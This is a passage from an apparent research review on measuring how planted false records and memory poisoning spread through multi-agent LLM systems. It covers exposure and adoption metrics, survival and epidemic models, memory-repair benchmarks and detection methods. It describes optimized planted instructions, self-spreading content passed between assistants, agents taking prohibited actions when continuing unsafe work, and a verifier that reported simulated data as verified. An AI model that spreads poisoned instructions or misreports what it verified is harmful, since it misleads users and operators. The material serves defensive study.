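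The agent followed the planted instruction in 14% to 24% of the sessions that retrieved it, depending on the memory system. After an optimizer revised the planted text to make it more effective, its descendants appeared in 37% to 63% of those sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records make an instruction look like established practice. The influence could also run the other way, since an agent that follows an instruction more often leaves more records of having done so.

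New records can also displace planted content. In series of up to 60 tasks, the planted behaviour became rarer over time in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which includes a block of core memory in every session, so an entry in that block doesn't have to compete with newer records for retrieval. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, all five systems retrieved the planted content less often.

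### Removing one memory and keeping the rest

An operator who can't list all the descendants of a planted record might ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, a single agent stored harmful content during an ordinary task. For example, the agent saved a supplier's temporary payment procedure without its end date, so the procedure looked permanent.

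In every case, the agent then received the same neutral request, which did not identify the harmful memory. A judge model compared the memory store before and after the repair, and the agent's own claims about the repair did not count. On average, 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the test for removing or neutralizing the harmful content, but only 62.5% passed the one for keeping the good memories, and 56.1% passed both.

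| | Kept all required good memories | Lost at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content removed** | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| **Harmful content still there** | 6.4% | 7.3% |

Agents thus failed more often by damaging good memories than by missing the bad one. The test for good memories was strict, since a single lost preference counted as a failure. The test for removal was fairly easy, however, because the repair started from a copy of the store made right after planting, before any later session had derived anything from the harmful content. The researchers checked only the final state of the store, so a repair could pass even if the agent later picked up the same content again.

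The results also varied widely. The table gives the share of cases that passed both tests, as a range over three models.

| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 46.3–87.5% | 37.1–51.2% |
| Mem0 | 35.1–86.0% | 31.8–62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8–86.7% | 32.2–55.2% |
| A-MEM | 87.6–93.3% | 21.2–48.9% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst result, depending on which agent software used it. A memory system's repair rate in one setup therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. Each case ran only once per combination of memory system and agent software, so small differences mean little.

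Some systems make it hard to delete a single record. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that the memory framework Cognee does not expose record identifiers through its public interface, so an outside program can't specify which record to delete. The paper proposes a common format for memory commands that works across such systems. Its software can send a deletion to several stores at once and continues if one fails, so a record could survive in a store that was offline. The paper also reports that the format's provenance field, which records where a memory came from, did the most to help recover a poisoned store in a companion benchmark called PurgeBench.

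A recovery score has to reflect how much of the error is gone (eradication), how much of the useful memory still works (utility) and how well the store resists the error's return (resistance to re-emergence). One way to combine them is to multiply the harmonic mean of the first two by the third. With an eradication of 0.9, a utility of 0.6 and a resistance of 0.5, this gives

2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36.

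The harmonic mean prevents an agent from earning a good score by deleting everything, because a utility of 0 makes the score 0. But a store with 0.6 on all three measures also scores 0.36, although it has kept far more of the error and is less likely to relapse. Averages can also hide failures, as the two MemSecBench rates show. The harmonic mean of 86.3% and 62.5% is also about 0.72, yet only 56.1% of the cases passed both tests.

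### A store that can only grow

Some stores are *append-only*: agents can add records but never change or remove them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that answers questions from such a store and writes its conclusions back. The store starts with planted false records, which make up 90% of it in the main experiment, and no attacker intervenes during a run.

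In some runs, the share of false records rose to almost 0.9938, the highest value the store could reach. This maximum fits a store that starts with nine false records and one true one and then gains 150 more. If all the new records are false, 159 of the 160 are false at the end. Nothing can remove a record, so even if all the new ones are true, the nine false ones remain and make up 9/160 of the store, or about 6%.

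Which way a run goes depends on what the agent writes next. Let f be the current share of false records, n the number of records and G(f) the chance that the next record is false. Each new record then changes the share by about

(G(f) − f)/n.

If nine out of ten records are false and the next one has a 70% chance of being false, the expected share of false records falls from 90% to 9.7/11, or 88%. With a 95% chance, it rises slightly. The agent is more likely to write a false record when more of the records it retrieves are false, and this feedback pushes the false share towards 0% or 100% in most runs.

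Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records and 39 with mostly true ones. Only eight finished in between, with a false share of roughly 31% to 51%. True records can come to outnumber false ones without anyone deleting anything, or the agent can keep adding to a false majority. An average over both kinds of run is misleading, because the mean described only 8.2% of the runs.

Starting with fewer false records did not reliably protect the store, as capture was most common when half of the initial records were false. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, the store was captured in all 20 runs. The agent's prior knowledge did help. In a version with 36 real facts, where the agent saw only false records, it copied them 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% of the time for those it knew best.

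The researchers also tried to steer the outcome. Verified records helped, and when the agent received them mattered more than how many it received. With the same number of verified records, three schedules led to capture in 20%, 33% and 40% of runs, against 47% in the comparison runs. Timing matters because one record changes the balance of a store of ten far more than that of a store of 150. A gate that admitted only consistent records raised the false share to 99.3% for every model, because new errors agreed with the false majority. This resembles the voting loop that Lin and colleagues describe.

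Labeling records with their origin made no difference unless the labels correlated with whether the records were true. This is consistent with the benefit of provenance in memorywire, because an operator can use a record's origin to decide what to delete, whereas an agent using an append-only store has to work out for itself which records to trust.

The capture rates apply to an agent that retrieves records at random. When the researchers ranked records by similarity to the question instead, the capture rate changed by 50 percentage points. Many real memory systems rank by similarity, so the 173 captured runs out of 220 can't be used to estimate how often they would fill up with errors.

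## Measures of spread and lifetime compared

The experiments so far measure spread in agents, actions, answers, stored claims and search results, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The differences are easier to see when every measure is applied to the same run. In this invented run, six agents, A to F, prepare an office move. The lease in their project folder ends on 31 March.

| Round | Event |
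|---|---|
| 1 | The experimenter plants the record "The lease ends on 30 June" under A's name |
| 2 | B reads the record and stores a summary with the same date |
| 3 | C reads the summary and plans the move for June. D reads the original, checks the lease and rejects the date |
| 5 | An operator corrects the original record |
| 6 | F reads the summary and repeats the date in a letter to the landlord |
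| 8 | The run ends with the summary still in the store |

E lists the furniture and reads nothing false. Nothing relevant happens in rounds 4 and 7.

### One log, many scores

Two agents, B and D, read the original. Four were exposed if the summary also counts, and three of those (B, C and F) adopted the date. Adoption is 75% of the exposed agents, 50% of the whole team, or 60% of the team without A. A is named as the record's author but neither wrote nor read it, so a program that relies on the author field would wrongly count A as a fourth adopter.

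The lifetime also has several values. The original was false for four rounds, and the last adoption came five rounds after planting. The claim persisted for at least seven rounds, a right-censored value because the summary was still there when the run ended. If the run had stopped in round 5, the log would have shown two adopters and a repaired record, but not F's letter.

The next table applies the measures from the earlier experiments to this log.

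| Measure | What it counts | What the log must contain | Score here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(t), Xie and colleagues | Share of agents that have adopted the claim | Every agent's output in every round | 50% at the end, if B and C keep the date | Exposed agents that reject the claim |
| Polluted rounds, Xie and colleagues | False context produced before an intervention | Time of each false output and of the intervention | Count stops in round 5 | F's letter |
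| Edit distance, Mazhar and colleagues | Changes in the sequence of actions | A matching clean run | None without a clean run | Wrong values on an unchanged path |
| Contamination depth, Wang | Agents with a contaminated output | A label for each agent's output | 3 | The route the error took |
| Surviving figures, Singh and Pawar | Planted values still recognizable at each stage | The text of each stage | Date present in F's letter | Conclusions drawn from the value |
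| Successes kept, Jia and colleagues | Tasks solved in the clean run and still solved with the fault | Results of both runs | None without a clean run | Errors that spare the final answer |
| Realised reach, CPB-Live | Agents that retrieved a false record | Every retrieval | 4 | Whether they adopted it |
| Propagation damage, CPB-Live | A consumer's reads while a false record is available | The consumer's reads and the state of the store | 7, if a consumer reads in rounds 2 to 8 | Actual harm |
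| Acceptance rate, shared-web study | Honest agents that accept the claim when asked | An answer from each agent in each round | Unknown, since nobody asked | What agents do with the claim |
| Recovery score | Error removed, useful memory kept, error not returning | The store before and after repair, and later sessions | One of two false records removed | Which of the three parts failed |

Edit distance would probably give an odd result for this run. D's check of the lease may be absent from the clean run, while B, C and F take the same actions in both runs but with a different date. All of the distance would then come from D, the agent that resisted the error.

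None of the counts of agents distinguishes C's internal plan, which a colleague can still change, from F's letter, which has left the office. Researchers who care about harm have to grade the outputs separately.

### The chance of passing an error on

Counts like these depend on who happened to read what. Software engineers have a measure that removes this dependence. *Error permeability*, which Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001) defined in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, is the probability that an error in one particular input of a module produces an error in one particular output:

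P = Pr(output k is wrong | input i is wrong).

Engineers estimate it from many paired runs, injecting one error per pair. For B, the input would be the lease record and the output would be the summary. In the log, B passed the error on once in one attempt and D did not pass it on, which is far too little data for an estimate. An experimenter could, however, give B the false record a hundred times.

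If the steps are independent, the probability that an error travels a whole path is the product of the permeabilities along it. If B copies the false date into its summary 80% of the time and F repeats what it finds in a summary 50% of the time, the error reaches the letter by this route 40% of the time. This product can be badly wrong when the same errors are hard to catch at every step, as with the gates in the financial chain. A software module's design fixes its inputs, but an agent often decides for itself what to look up, so a study also needs to measure how often F opens the summary.

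Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, measure something related in single agents that carry out household tasks and play Minecraft in simulations. These agents make their own errors, and nobody plants any. Let eₜ be 1 if the action at step t breaks the task's rules or departs from a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The *error propagation rate* at lag k is

EPRₖ = Pr(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) − Pr(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 0).

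An EPR₃ of 0.4 means that an error is 40 percentage points more likely three steps after an error than three steps after a correct action. The *propagation attenuation coefficient* (PAC) measures how fast the risk fades, so a larger value means a faster recovery. It is the negative slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of Pr(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) against the lag k. If that probability halves with every step, PAC is ln 2, or about 0.69.

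The office log can be scored this way by treating each round as a step and counting it as an error if any agent adopts the date in it. Rounds 2, 3 and 6 are then errors. An error directly follows one of these three rounds and two of the four correct rounds that have a successor, so EPR₁ is 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. EPR₃ is 1/2 − 0, or 0.5. EPR₁ is negative because F's adoption in round 6 follows a correct round, although it depends on what B wrote in round 2. PAC is undefined here because no error occurs exactly two rounds after another, which would mean taking the logarithm of zero. Eight rounds are very few, but a delay between writing and reading would blur these measures in a longer log too.

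A positive EPR doesn't prove that one error caused the next. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of an error at every step, and half are easy, with a 10% chance, and that no error ever affects a later step. An error is therefore more likely to come from a hard task. Across all tasks, the chance of an error is 43% after an error and 24% after a correct step. EPR is then 0.19 at every lag, and PAC is 0, as if the agent never recovered.

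On the household tasks, EPR₁₀ was 0.082 for ReCAPA, about 0.3 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, and above 0.45 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Zeng and colleagues mention that the estimate requires proper conditioning, which would include comparing runs of similar difficulty. The definition of an error may also favour ReCAPA, which they trained on example trajectories, over general models that may solve a task by a different route. Planting errors avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, because the experimenter decides which runs receive them.

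### Records that are used and records that survive

D's rejection and the operator's correction are different kinds of success, and a measure should be able to tell them apart. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, define separate rates for the stages of a poisoned memory, each with its own denominator:

- The *write rate* is the share of attempts to store a poisoned item that succeed.
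- The *persistence rate* is the share of stored poisoned items that are still active after a period without use.
- The *poisoned-memory use rate* (PMUR) is the share of poisoned items found by a search that pass the filter and enter an agent's prompt.
- PMUR-A is the share of agents, not counting the attackers, whose prompt contained at least one poisoned item.

Both PMUR and PMUR-A measure exposure in the sense used here, despite the word "use" in their names, because they only track whether poisoned records reach the prompt. In the office log, PMUR-A is 80% (B, C, D and F out of five, leaving out A) if the summary counts as poisoned and 40% if only the original does. The persistence rate at the end is 50% if both records count and zero if only the original does.

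A system can have a low PMUR and a high persistence rate when a filter keeps catching a record that nobody removes. It then depends on the filter working at every search. Xiong and colleagues compared a guard that acted only at retrieval with one that also acted when agents stored, shared or reused a memory. Both used the same risk score. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, and each team had eight agents, three of them attackers, running on a Gemma model. With the retrieval-only guard, 21.6% of agent outputs both followed the retrieval of a poisoned item and failed the task, compared with 0.1% with the full guard. The 21.6% is an average over four communication networks with results from 2.5% to 52.5%, so I would not rely on its exact size.

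The measure in that comparison, *retrieval-damage ASR* (RDA), counts damaged outputs, while the success rate, MDSR, counts tasks in which enough of the honest agents answer correctly. The two can therefore add up to more than 100%. For example, if three of the five honest agents are right and the other two fail after reading a poisoned item, the task is a success under the rule for LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, but 40% of the outputs are damaged. Undefended Gemma teams on that benchmark had an MDSR of 38.2% and an RDA of 67.8%, which add up to 106%.

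RDA also counts failures that would have happened anyway. In AppWorld, an existing filter called PIGuard would look almost perfect judged by RDA alone, which fell from 68.8% to 0.3% for the Gemma teams, but their success rate rose only from 24.1% to 24.8%. Either the poisoned memories had not caused most of the failures, or the filter replaced one cause of failure with another, perhaps by removing useful memories.

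### Chains cut off by the end of a run

The summary in the office log might have misled another agent if the run had continued to round 9. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before all its patients have recovered, and they handle it with survival analysis. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies this method to the number of times planted content passes from one AI assistant to another.

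The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and private settings, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants were connected only by the documents their users exchanged. The experiment began with one document containing an instruction designed to spread, which the researchers had tuned separately for each model. The rates below therefore can't be applied to an ordinary false date, but the method can.

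An assistant that adopts the content from the planted document is at *hop 1*. If it then writes a document that passes the content to another assistant, the content reaches hop 2, and so on. For each hop h, the survival curve gives the share of runs in which the content reached at least that hop.

Runs that end too early pull this curve down. The researchers treat a run's depth as right-censored if every assistant was affected by the end, or if the run ended within three time steps of the deepest hop. Three steps was the 90th percentile of the delays between hops. They count any other chain as stopped, and then use the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which multiplies the chances of continuing at each hop:

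Ŝ(h) = Ŝ(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × … × (1 − dₕ₋₁/nₕ₋₁).

Here nⱼ is the number of runs that reached hop j, and dⱼ is the number that stopped there.

In an invented example, ten runs reach hop 1. Two stop there, and eight reach hop 2. Of those eight, one stops, two are cut off by the end of the run, and five reach hop 3, where they are also cut off. The plain share that reached hop 3 is 50%. The estimate that accounts for cut-off runs is 80% for hop 2 and 80% × (1 − 1/8), or 70%, for hop 3.

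The formula treats chains that were cut off as if they had continued. The two runs that ended at hop 2 stay among the eight in the denominator but don't count as stopped, which raises the estimate. Using only the six runs with a known outcome gives 0.8 × 5/6, or 67%. The difference is small here, but it can grow when most runs are censored.

The researchers also fit a single *continuation probability* per hop, which is the number of hops after the first divided by the sum of those hops and the observed stops. The ten runs have 13 such hops and three stops, so the estimate is 13/16, or 0.81. This version treats a cut-off chain as having an unknown next step. The table shows the observed results for four models, the fitted probability, and the number of hops it takes for half the surviving chains to stop at that probability.

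| Model | Reached hop 1 | Reached hop 4 | Continuation per hop | Hops to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 0.71 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 0.84 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 0.93 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 0.98 | 34 |

The end of the simulation cut off 65 of DeepSeek's 69 runs, so the estimate that 85% of its chains would survive to hop 7 rests on four observed stops. The half-life of 34 hops is an extrapolation far beyond groups of at most 12 assistants, and it would fall to 11 hops if the continuation probability were 0.94 instead of 0.98.

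The three-step rule can also declare a chain dead too early, as when the lease error is declared over in round 5. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, one chain that the rule would have declared dead paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed, because its documents were still in circulation. The cut-off was set so that about a tenth of the observed delays were at least that long, so some chains counted as stopped in the smaller groups may only have paused until another assistant read their documents.

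*Share-Borne AI Virus* also separates two quantities that the depth of a chain combines. *Encounter*, the chance that a document an unaffected assistant reads contains the planted content, ranged from 0.18 to 0.55. *Conversion*, the chance that the assistant then takes up the content, was higher, from 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.00 for DeepSeek. These correspond to exposure and adoption, calculated per read. The office log gives a rough conversion rate of three in four but no encounter rate, because that requires counting every harmless read too, including all of E's.

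### Reproduction and recovery

Epidemiologists measure spread with the *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases that one case causes. In the simulations with 30 assistants, those affected early on passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The number fell below 1 once few unaffected assistants were left.

Restricting the average to early adopters matters because the average over all adopters is always below 1 in a finished run that started from a planted record. Each adopter has one source, and at least one adopter got the error from the planted record itself, so there are fewer transmissions between agents than adopters. In the office log, B's summary misled C and F, and those two misled nobody, so the average over all three adopters is 2/3. The number is informative only if researchers fix in advance which adopters count.

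Individual cases also vary widely around the average. Of the affected assistants in the larger simulations, 53% passed the content to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. One document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 cases in its run trace back to it. Fixing the assistant that wrote the document would not have stopped the document from affecting others.

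In a mathematical model, the reproduction number also depends on recovery. The one in Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, a study of defences for agent memory, divides N agents into those not yet infected (U), those infected (I) and those recovered. In each step, βUI/N agents become infected and γI recover. The ratio R₀ = β/γ is the reproduction number at the start. An infection grows at first if R₀ is above 1. If recovered agents are immune, the share z that ever becomes infected satisfies

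1 − z = e^(−R₀z).

With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, R₀ is 2 and z, the share of agents ever infected, is about 80%, though none are infected in the end. If recovered agents can be infected again, the infected share settles permanently at 1 − γ/β, which is 50%. An erratum in the paper corrects an earlier version that used 1 − γ/β for the model without reinfection.

The choice between them depends on what an agent remembers. D rejected the date after checking the lease. If it forgets this by the next session, it may read the summary and adopt the date, so immunity would be a poor assumption. Both versions also leave out the store. In the model, an infected agent must have contact with others to pass anything on, but B's summary can mislead a reader long after B has learned the right date.

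Recovery is the hardest part to observe. Agents rarely say that they have dropped a claim, and an agent that stops mentioning it may just have moved on to other work. To estimate γ, researchers would have to ask each adopter the same question repeatedly, without including new evidence in it.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose an epidemic explanation but test its parts separately. Across four model configurations, agents took a prohibited action in at most one of 20 scenarios under normal conditions, and in 8 to 19 when they had to continue unsafe work that another model had begun. In a separate test without any language model, text passed between two software containers that a user might assume to be isolated. Wu and colleagues state that these results don't demonstrate self-sustaining spread. They found a high adoption rate after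 forced exposure and a possible route for exposure, but calculating a reproduction number would also require the rate at which agents use that route and pass the unsafe work on.

### Exposure in a simulation

A curve of exposure can look like an epidemic even if no agent believed the planted errors. Gowda simulated 20 agents that shared a memory of 200 ordinary entries and five poisoned ones. Half the agents had been exposed by step 5, 90% by step 14, and all by the end of the simulation at step 30.

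These figures count agents whose searches had returned a poisoned entry. Gowda set a fixed probability of 0.30 that such an agent would store the content again, instead of letting the agent decide. The simulation therefore shows how often searches return poisoned entries under these assumptions, but not how often agents would adopt them.

A different test in the paper gives reason to expect much less adoption. When GPT-4o-mini received poisoned entries and had to reply in text, it carried out the attacker's action in 0% of cases for the type of entry used in the simulation and in 20% for another type. The rate for this second type rose to 48% when the model could use tools. A team of such agents could be 100% exposed with hardly any adoption.

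The curve isn't strong evidence of agents infecting one another either. If every agent had a constant 15% chance of exposure per step, independently of the rest, the exposed share would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, after five steps and 1 − 0.85¹⁴, or 90%, after 14. That fits both published points without any spread between agents. A second condition, using one version of the defence, supports this reading. Agents added 18 poisoned entries instead of 23, but exposure reached 50% and 90% at the same steps. The original entries were apparently enough to produce this exposure, as the planted documents were in CPB-Live.

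A cumulative count of exposed agents also cannot fall. If agents have even a small constant chance of meeting the error at each step, the count will approach 100% of agents given enough steps, so "final spread" partly measures how long the simulation ran. The composite defence kept exposure at zero for all 30 steps, which is more informative, but this result also describes only what the searches returned.

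### Detecting adoption

With real agents, researchers have to detect the planted content and its effects in text. Searches for the exact wording miss paraphrases, and classifiers can miss them too.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive and later agents had neutral instructions. A running summary served as memory. The main test had 200 paired runs with GPT-4o-mini. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

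Every summary passed. The average score was 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the neutral ones. The replies that followed nevertheless scored 0.141 on average in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. Wang and colleagues call this difference of 0.140 the *sub-threshold propagation gap*:

SPG = (average toxicity of the next reply after a hostile start) − (the same after a neutral start),

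counting only replies whose stored summary the classifier had passed as clean.

The 0.140 figure overstates the summary's influence, because the agents in this test also saw the message they were replying to, which could itself be hostile. When they saw only the summary, SPG was 0.097, but the average toxicity of the neutral agents' messages was only 0.012 higher in the hostile runs. All summaries passed the filter in this condition too, so the two measures should be close if they cover the same replies. They apparently cover different replies, and 0.012 seems the safer estimate of how much a clean-looking summary alone changed the other agents' behaviour.

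The approach is still useful for false facts. Researchers can search agents' inputs for the planted date, take the agents for which the search found no trace of it, and compare how often their outputs are wrong in planted and clean runs. If the planted runs have clearly more errors, the search has missed some of the exposure. This works even if researchers don't know what form the date took as it spread. It requires enough pairs to separate the effect from the noise floor, and it gives a rate for the group, so it can't show whether a particular agent was exposed.

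Detection is also easier before a summary exists. In the same study, rewriting completed summaries left SPG at 0.086, while cleaning hostile messages before they reached the summary reduced it to 0.0006 or less. A study of false records should likewise label the original and each descendant as agents write them, and keep the links between them, instead of searching for the error at the end.

Most studies use a language model as a judge, and its mistakes can be corrected for if their rates are known. If the judge finds a share h of the true adoptions and raises a false alarm on a share f of the other outputs, the true adoption rate is

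(observed rate − f) / (h − f).

If the judge has a hit rate (h) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5%, an observed adoption rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 33%. An observed rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of only 1.3%, because most of the detections are false alarms. Low adoption rates, which make a defence look good or a strong model look safe, are therefore the least reliable. Running the judge on the clean runs estimates f with little extra work, but estimating h requires people to label a sample of the planted runs.

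### What a study should report

Many of the disagreements between studies would be easier to settle if each published a few basic counts alongside its own index. At a minimum, a study should report:

- **The planted error.** Its wording, its injection point, the authority it carries, and whether the agents could find the correct value elsewhere.
- **The agents.** The models and their instructions, the number of agents, and whether the seeded agent is part of the count.
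- **Exposure and adoption.** Both numbers separately, for the original record and for its descendants, with the total number of reads.
- **Times.** The rounds of planting, first and last adoption, correction and the end of the run, with a mark on every lifetime that is right-censored.
- **Clean runs.** The same tasks without the planted error, scored by the same detector.
- **The detector.** Its rates of misses and false alarms on a sample that people have labelled.
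- **The separate runs.** The results of each run, because an average can describe almost none of them, as in the append-only store that usually ended up either mostly true or mostly false.

In the office move example, the planted date reached four of the five agents other than A, two through the original record and two through one descendant. Three agents adopted it, in rounds 2, 3 and 6. An operator corrected the original in round 5, but the descendant was still in the store when the run ended in round 8, so the claim's lifetime was at least seven rounds.

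## Whether planted errors behave like errors agents make themselves

In the office move, the experimenter knew which date was false, which record contained it and in which round it was added. When an agent makes its own mistake, researchers have to reconstruct these details from the log, so a comparison of planted errors with agents' own errors depends partly on how well they do this.

### Tracing 95 unplanted failures

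Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the failures in 95 runs of six multi-agent systems back to their origins. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at GAIA and a similar benchmark. Of the 95 runs, 59 used CaptainAgent, where a manager puts together a group of experts, and 29 used Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other agents.

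For each run, an annotator read the whole log and recorded the origin, which is the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. The annotator also recorded each later point where the run reused the wrong state (a hop), the step where the failure became visible, and any earlier evidence against the error.

The median number of hops between origin and symptom was five, with a range of two to eight. A hop can take place within a single agent, so five hops doesn't mean that five agents adopted the error. The annotator marked the wrong state as kept and reused in 74 runs. The other 21 lack this mark, which doesn't quite fit with every run having at least two hops. The hops may include the origin and the symptom, or the mark may have required more than simple reuse.

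The errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so planting an error near the start is fairly realistic. A planted false fact is less realistic as a type of error, because it resembles a fabrication or a misreading much more than a bad decision. Forty failures began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, 25 with a fabrication and 10 with a misread observation.

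In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on, which together make up 88% of the 68. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

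### What a sample of failed runs leaves out

The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any run that succeeded because an agent noticed the contradiction and repaired the error. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. This selection also helps explain why, in the 34 runs where Wang and colleagues recorded agents responding to a problem, no response completely removed the wrong state.

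*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this bias can be. In one of its tests, a single agent changed flight reservations with a tool that reported success without saving the change. Across five models, the agent saw the unchanged reservation before it first used the false report in 57 of 141 runs. It avoided the error in 40 of those 57 and disregarded the evidence in the other 17, or 30%. A sample of only the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the report would include those 17 runs but none of the 40, so the rate would appear to be 100%. The 30% isn't a general figure, because 28 of the 40 successes came from GPT-5.6 Luna.

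Sampling only failed runs makes unplanted errors look more persistent and widespread than they are. One remedy is to also trace successful runs, using the same protocol. Another is to compare the failed runs only with failed runs that had planted errors.

Collections of planted errors can have the same bias. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This suits its purpose of training models to identify the faulty agent, but it leaves out every planted error that the agents repaired.

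Some unplanted failures may have causes other than the traced error. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The agents might have corrected their earlier errors if the runs had continued, so the lifetimes of those errors are right-censored.

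### One annotator per run

Wang and colleagues could not measure annotator agreement because one instance of Claude annotated each run, and no person or second model repeated the work. The only outside comparison is with labels in Who&When, where people had marked the *decisive step*, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude marked as the error's origin matched the decisive step exactly in 45% of 88 runs and was within one step of it in 59%.

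Agreement within one step was 66% in the CaptainAgent runs and 45% in the Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One result is more impressive because its runs were longer, which makes a chance match less likely. A random guess would land within one step about 9% of the time in a run of 33 steps, the Magentic-One median, but about 31% of the time in a run of nine steps, the CaptainAgent median. Agreement shouldn't be expected to be perfect, because the earliest fault can come before the decisive step.

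In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin at a later step than the human label did. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that in most of them, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. Agents therefore repair some of their own mistakes, even in runs that fail. But nobody has checked the results on hops, reuse or unused evidence against human judgment, and these matter most for a comparison with planted errors.

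### False input for one agent or for all

Yu and colleagues, whose method for predicting the spread of errors was described earlier, also measured how much planted errors reduced accuracy. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several documents. To plant a factual error, they changed a name, relation, date or quantity with a *minimal fluent edit*, which leaves unrelated content unchanged. Clumsy wording or missing text is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy.

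The planted errors reached either every agent that received the shared input (*common exposure*) or only one of them (*localized exposure*). Averaged over six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points with common exposure, depending on the model, but by only about 2 to 4 points with localized exposure.

The comparison shows that the damage does not depend on the false text alone. It does not establish that the number of readers explains the difference, because showing every agent the false version presumably also removes the correct version from the shared input. A third condition could separate these explanations by giving every agent the false version and one of them the original as well.

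The size of the drop also depends on the starting score, since a team that starts at 38% can lose at most 38 points. With Qwen2.5-14B, a mesh fell from 38% to 8% under common exposure, while a workflow with feedback fell only from 34% to 28%. The small losses under localized exposure need to be checked against the variation between repeated clean runs, because the workflows were compared at a temperature of 0.7.

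Localized exposure is probably closer to how most errors agents make themselves begin, with one agent's wrong belief or decision. If so, many of these errors may do little damage, and a collection of failed runs would contain mainly the more damaging ones.

### A change of style and a restored role

Yu and colleagues also disabled some agents by telling them to return only a placeholder. In a control condition, they changed only how the agent presented its output. If accuracy fell as much in this condition, the cause could be changing the prompt at all rather than the missing work. They give no separate result for this control, so it does not yet rule out this explanation.

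The same control would be useful for a false record. An experimenter could change "The delivery is on 14 May" to "Delivery takes place on 14 May" and compare the effect with that of changing the date to 21 May. If both edits changed the agents' actions equally often, the false date would not explain the changes.

In the restoration test, Qwen2.5-14B teams with roles disabled answered about 17% of the questions correctly. When the researchers used their model to choose one agent and restored its original instructions, accuracy rose to about 31%, compared with 32% for intact teams. The questions were therefore not simply too hard for these teams, and the result strongly suggests that the missing roles caused most of the loss.

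However, it provides little evidence about how long an error lasts, because restoring the role meant rerunning the whole task from the beginning, with nothing left over from the faulty run. Disabling an agent also leaves content missing rather than making it false. To test how long a false record lasts, researchers would have to correct it during the run and let the agents continue with whatever they had already derived from it.

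Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about unplanted failures. They estimated that restoring an agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. They based these judgments on reading the logs, whereas Yu and colleagues ran the restored teams.

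### Planted and unplanted failures side by side

Planting an error can leave traces in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark that plants errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step. They trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. From the agent's written reasoning alone, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another.

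They also tested methods on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds of failure. The table shows how often each method identified the first faulty turn.

| Method | 108 planted failures | 55 unplanted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, all turns so far | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Part of the classifier's gap may come from the tasks, because every coding failure was planted and most agentic failures were not. On agentic tasks alone, the gap fell from 45.7 points to 12.5, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. But in a separate set of 468 agentic failures, a turn's wording helped identify planted errors beyond what its position, length and format revealed, while it did not help identify unplanted ones.

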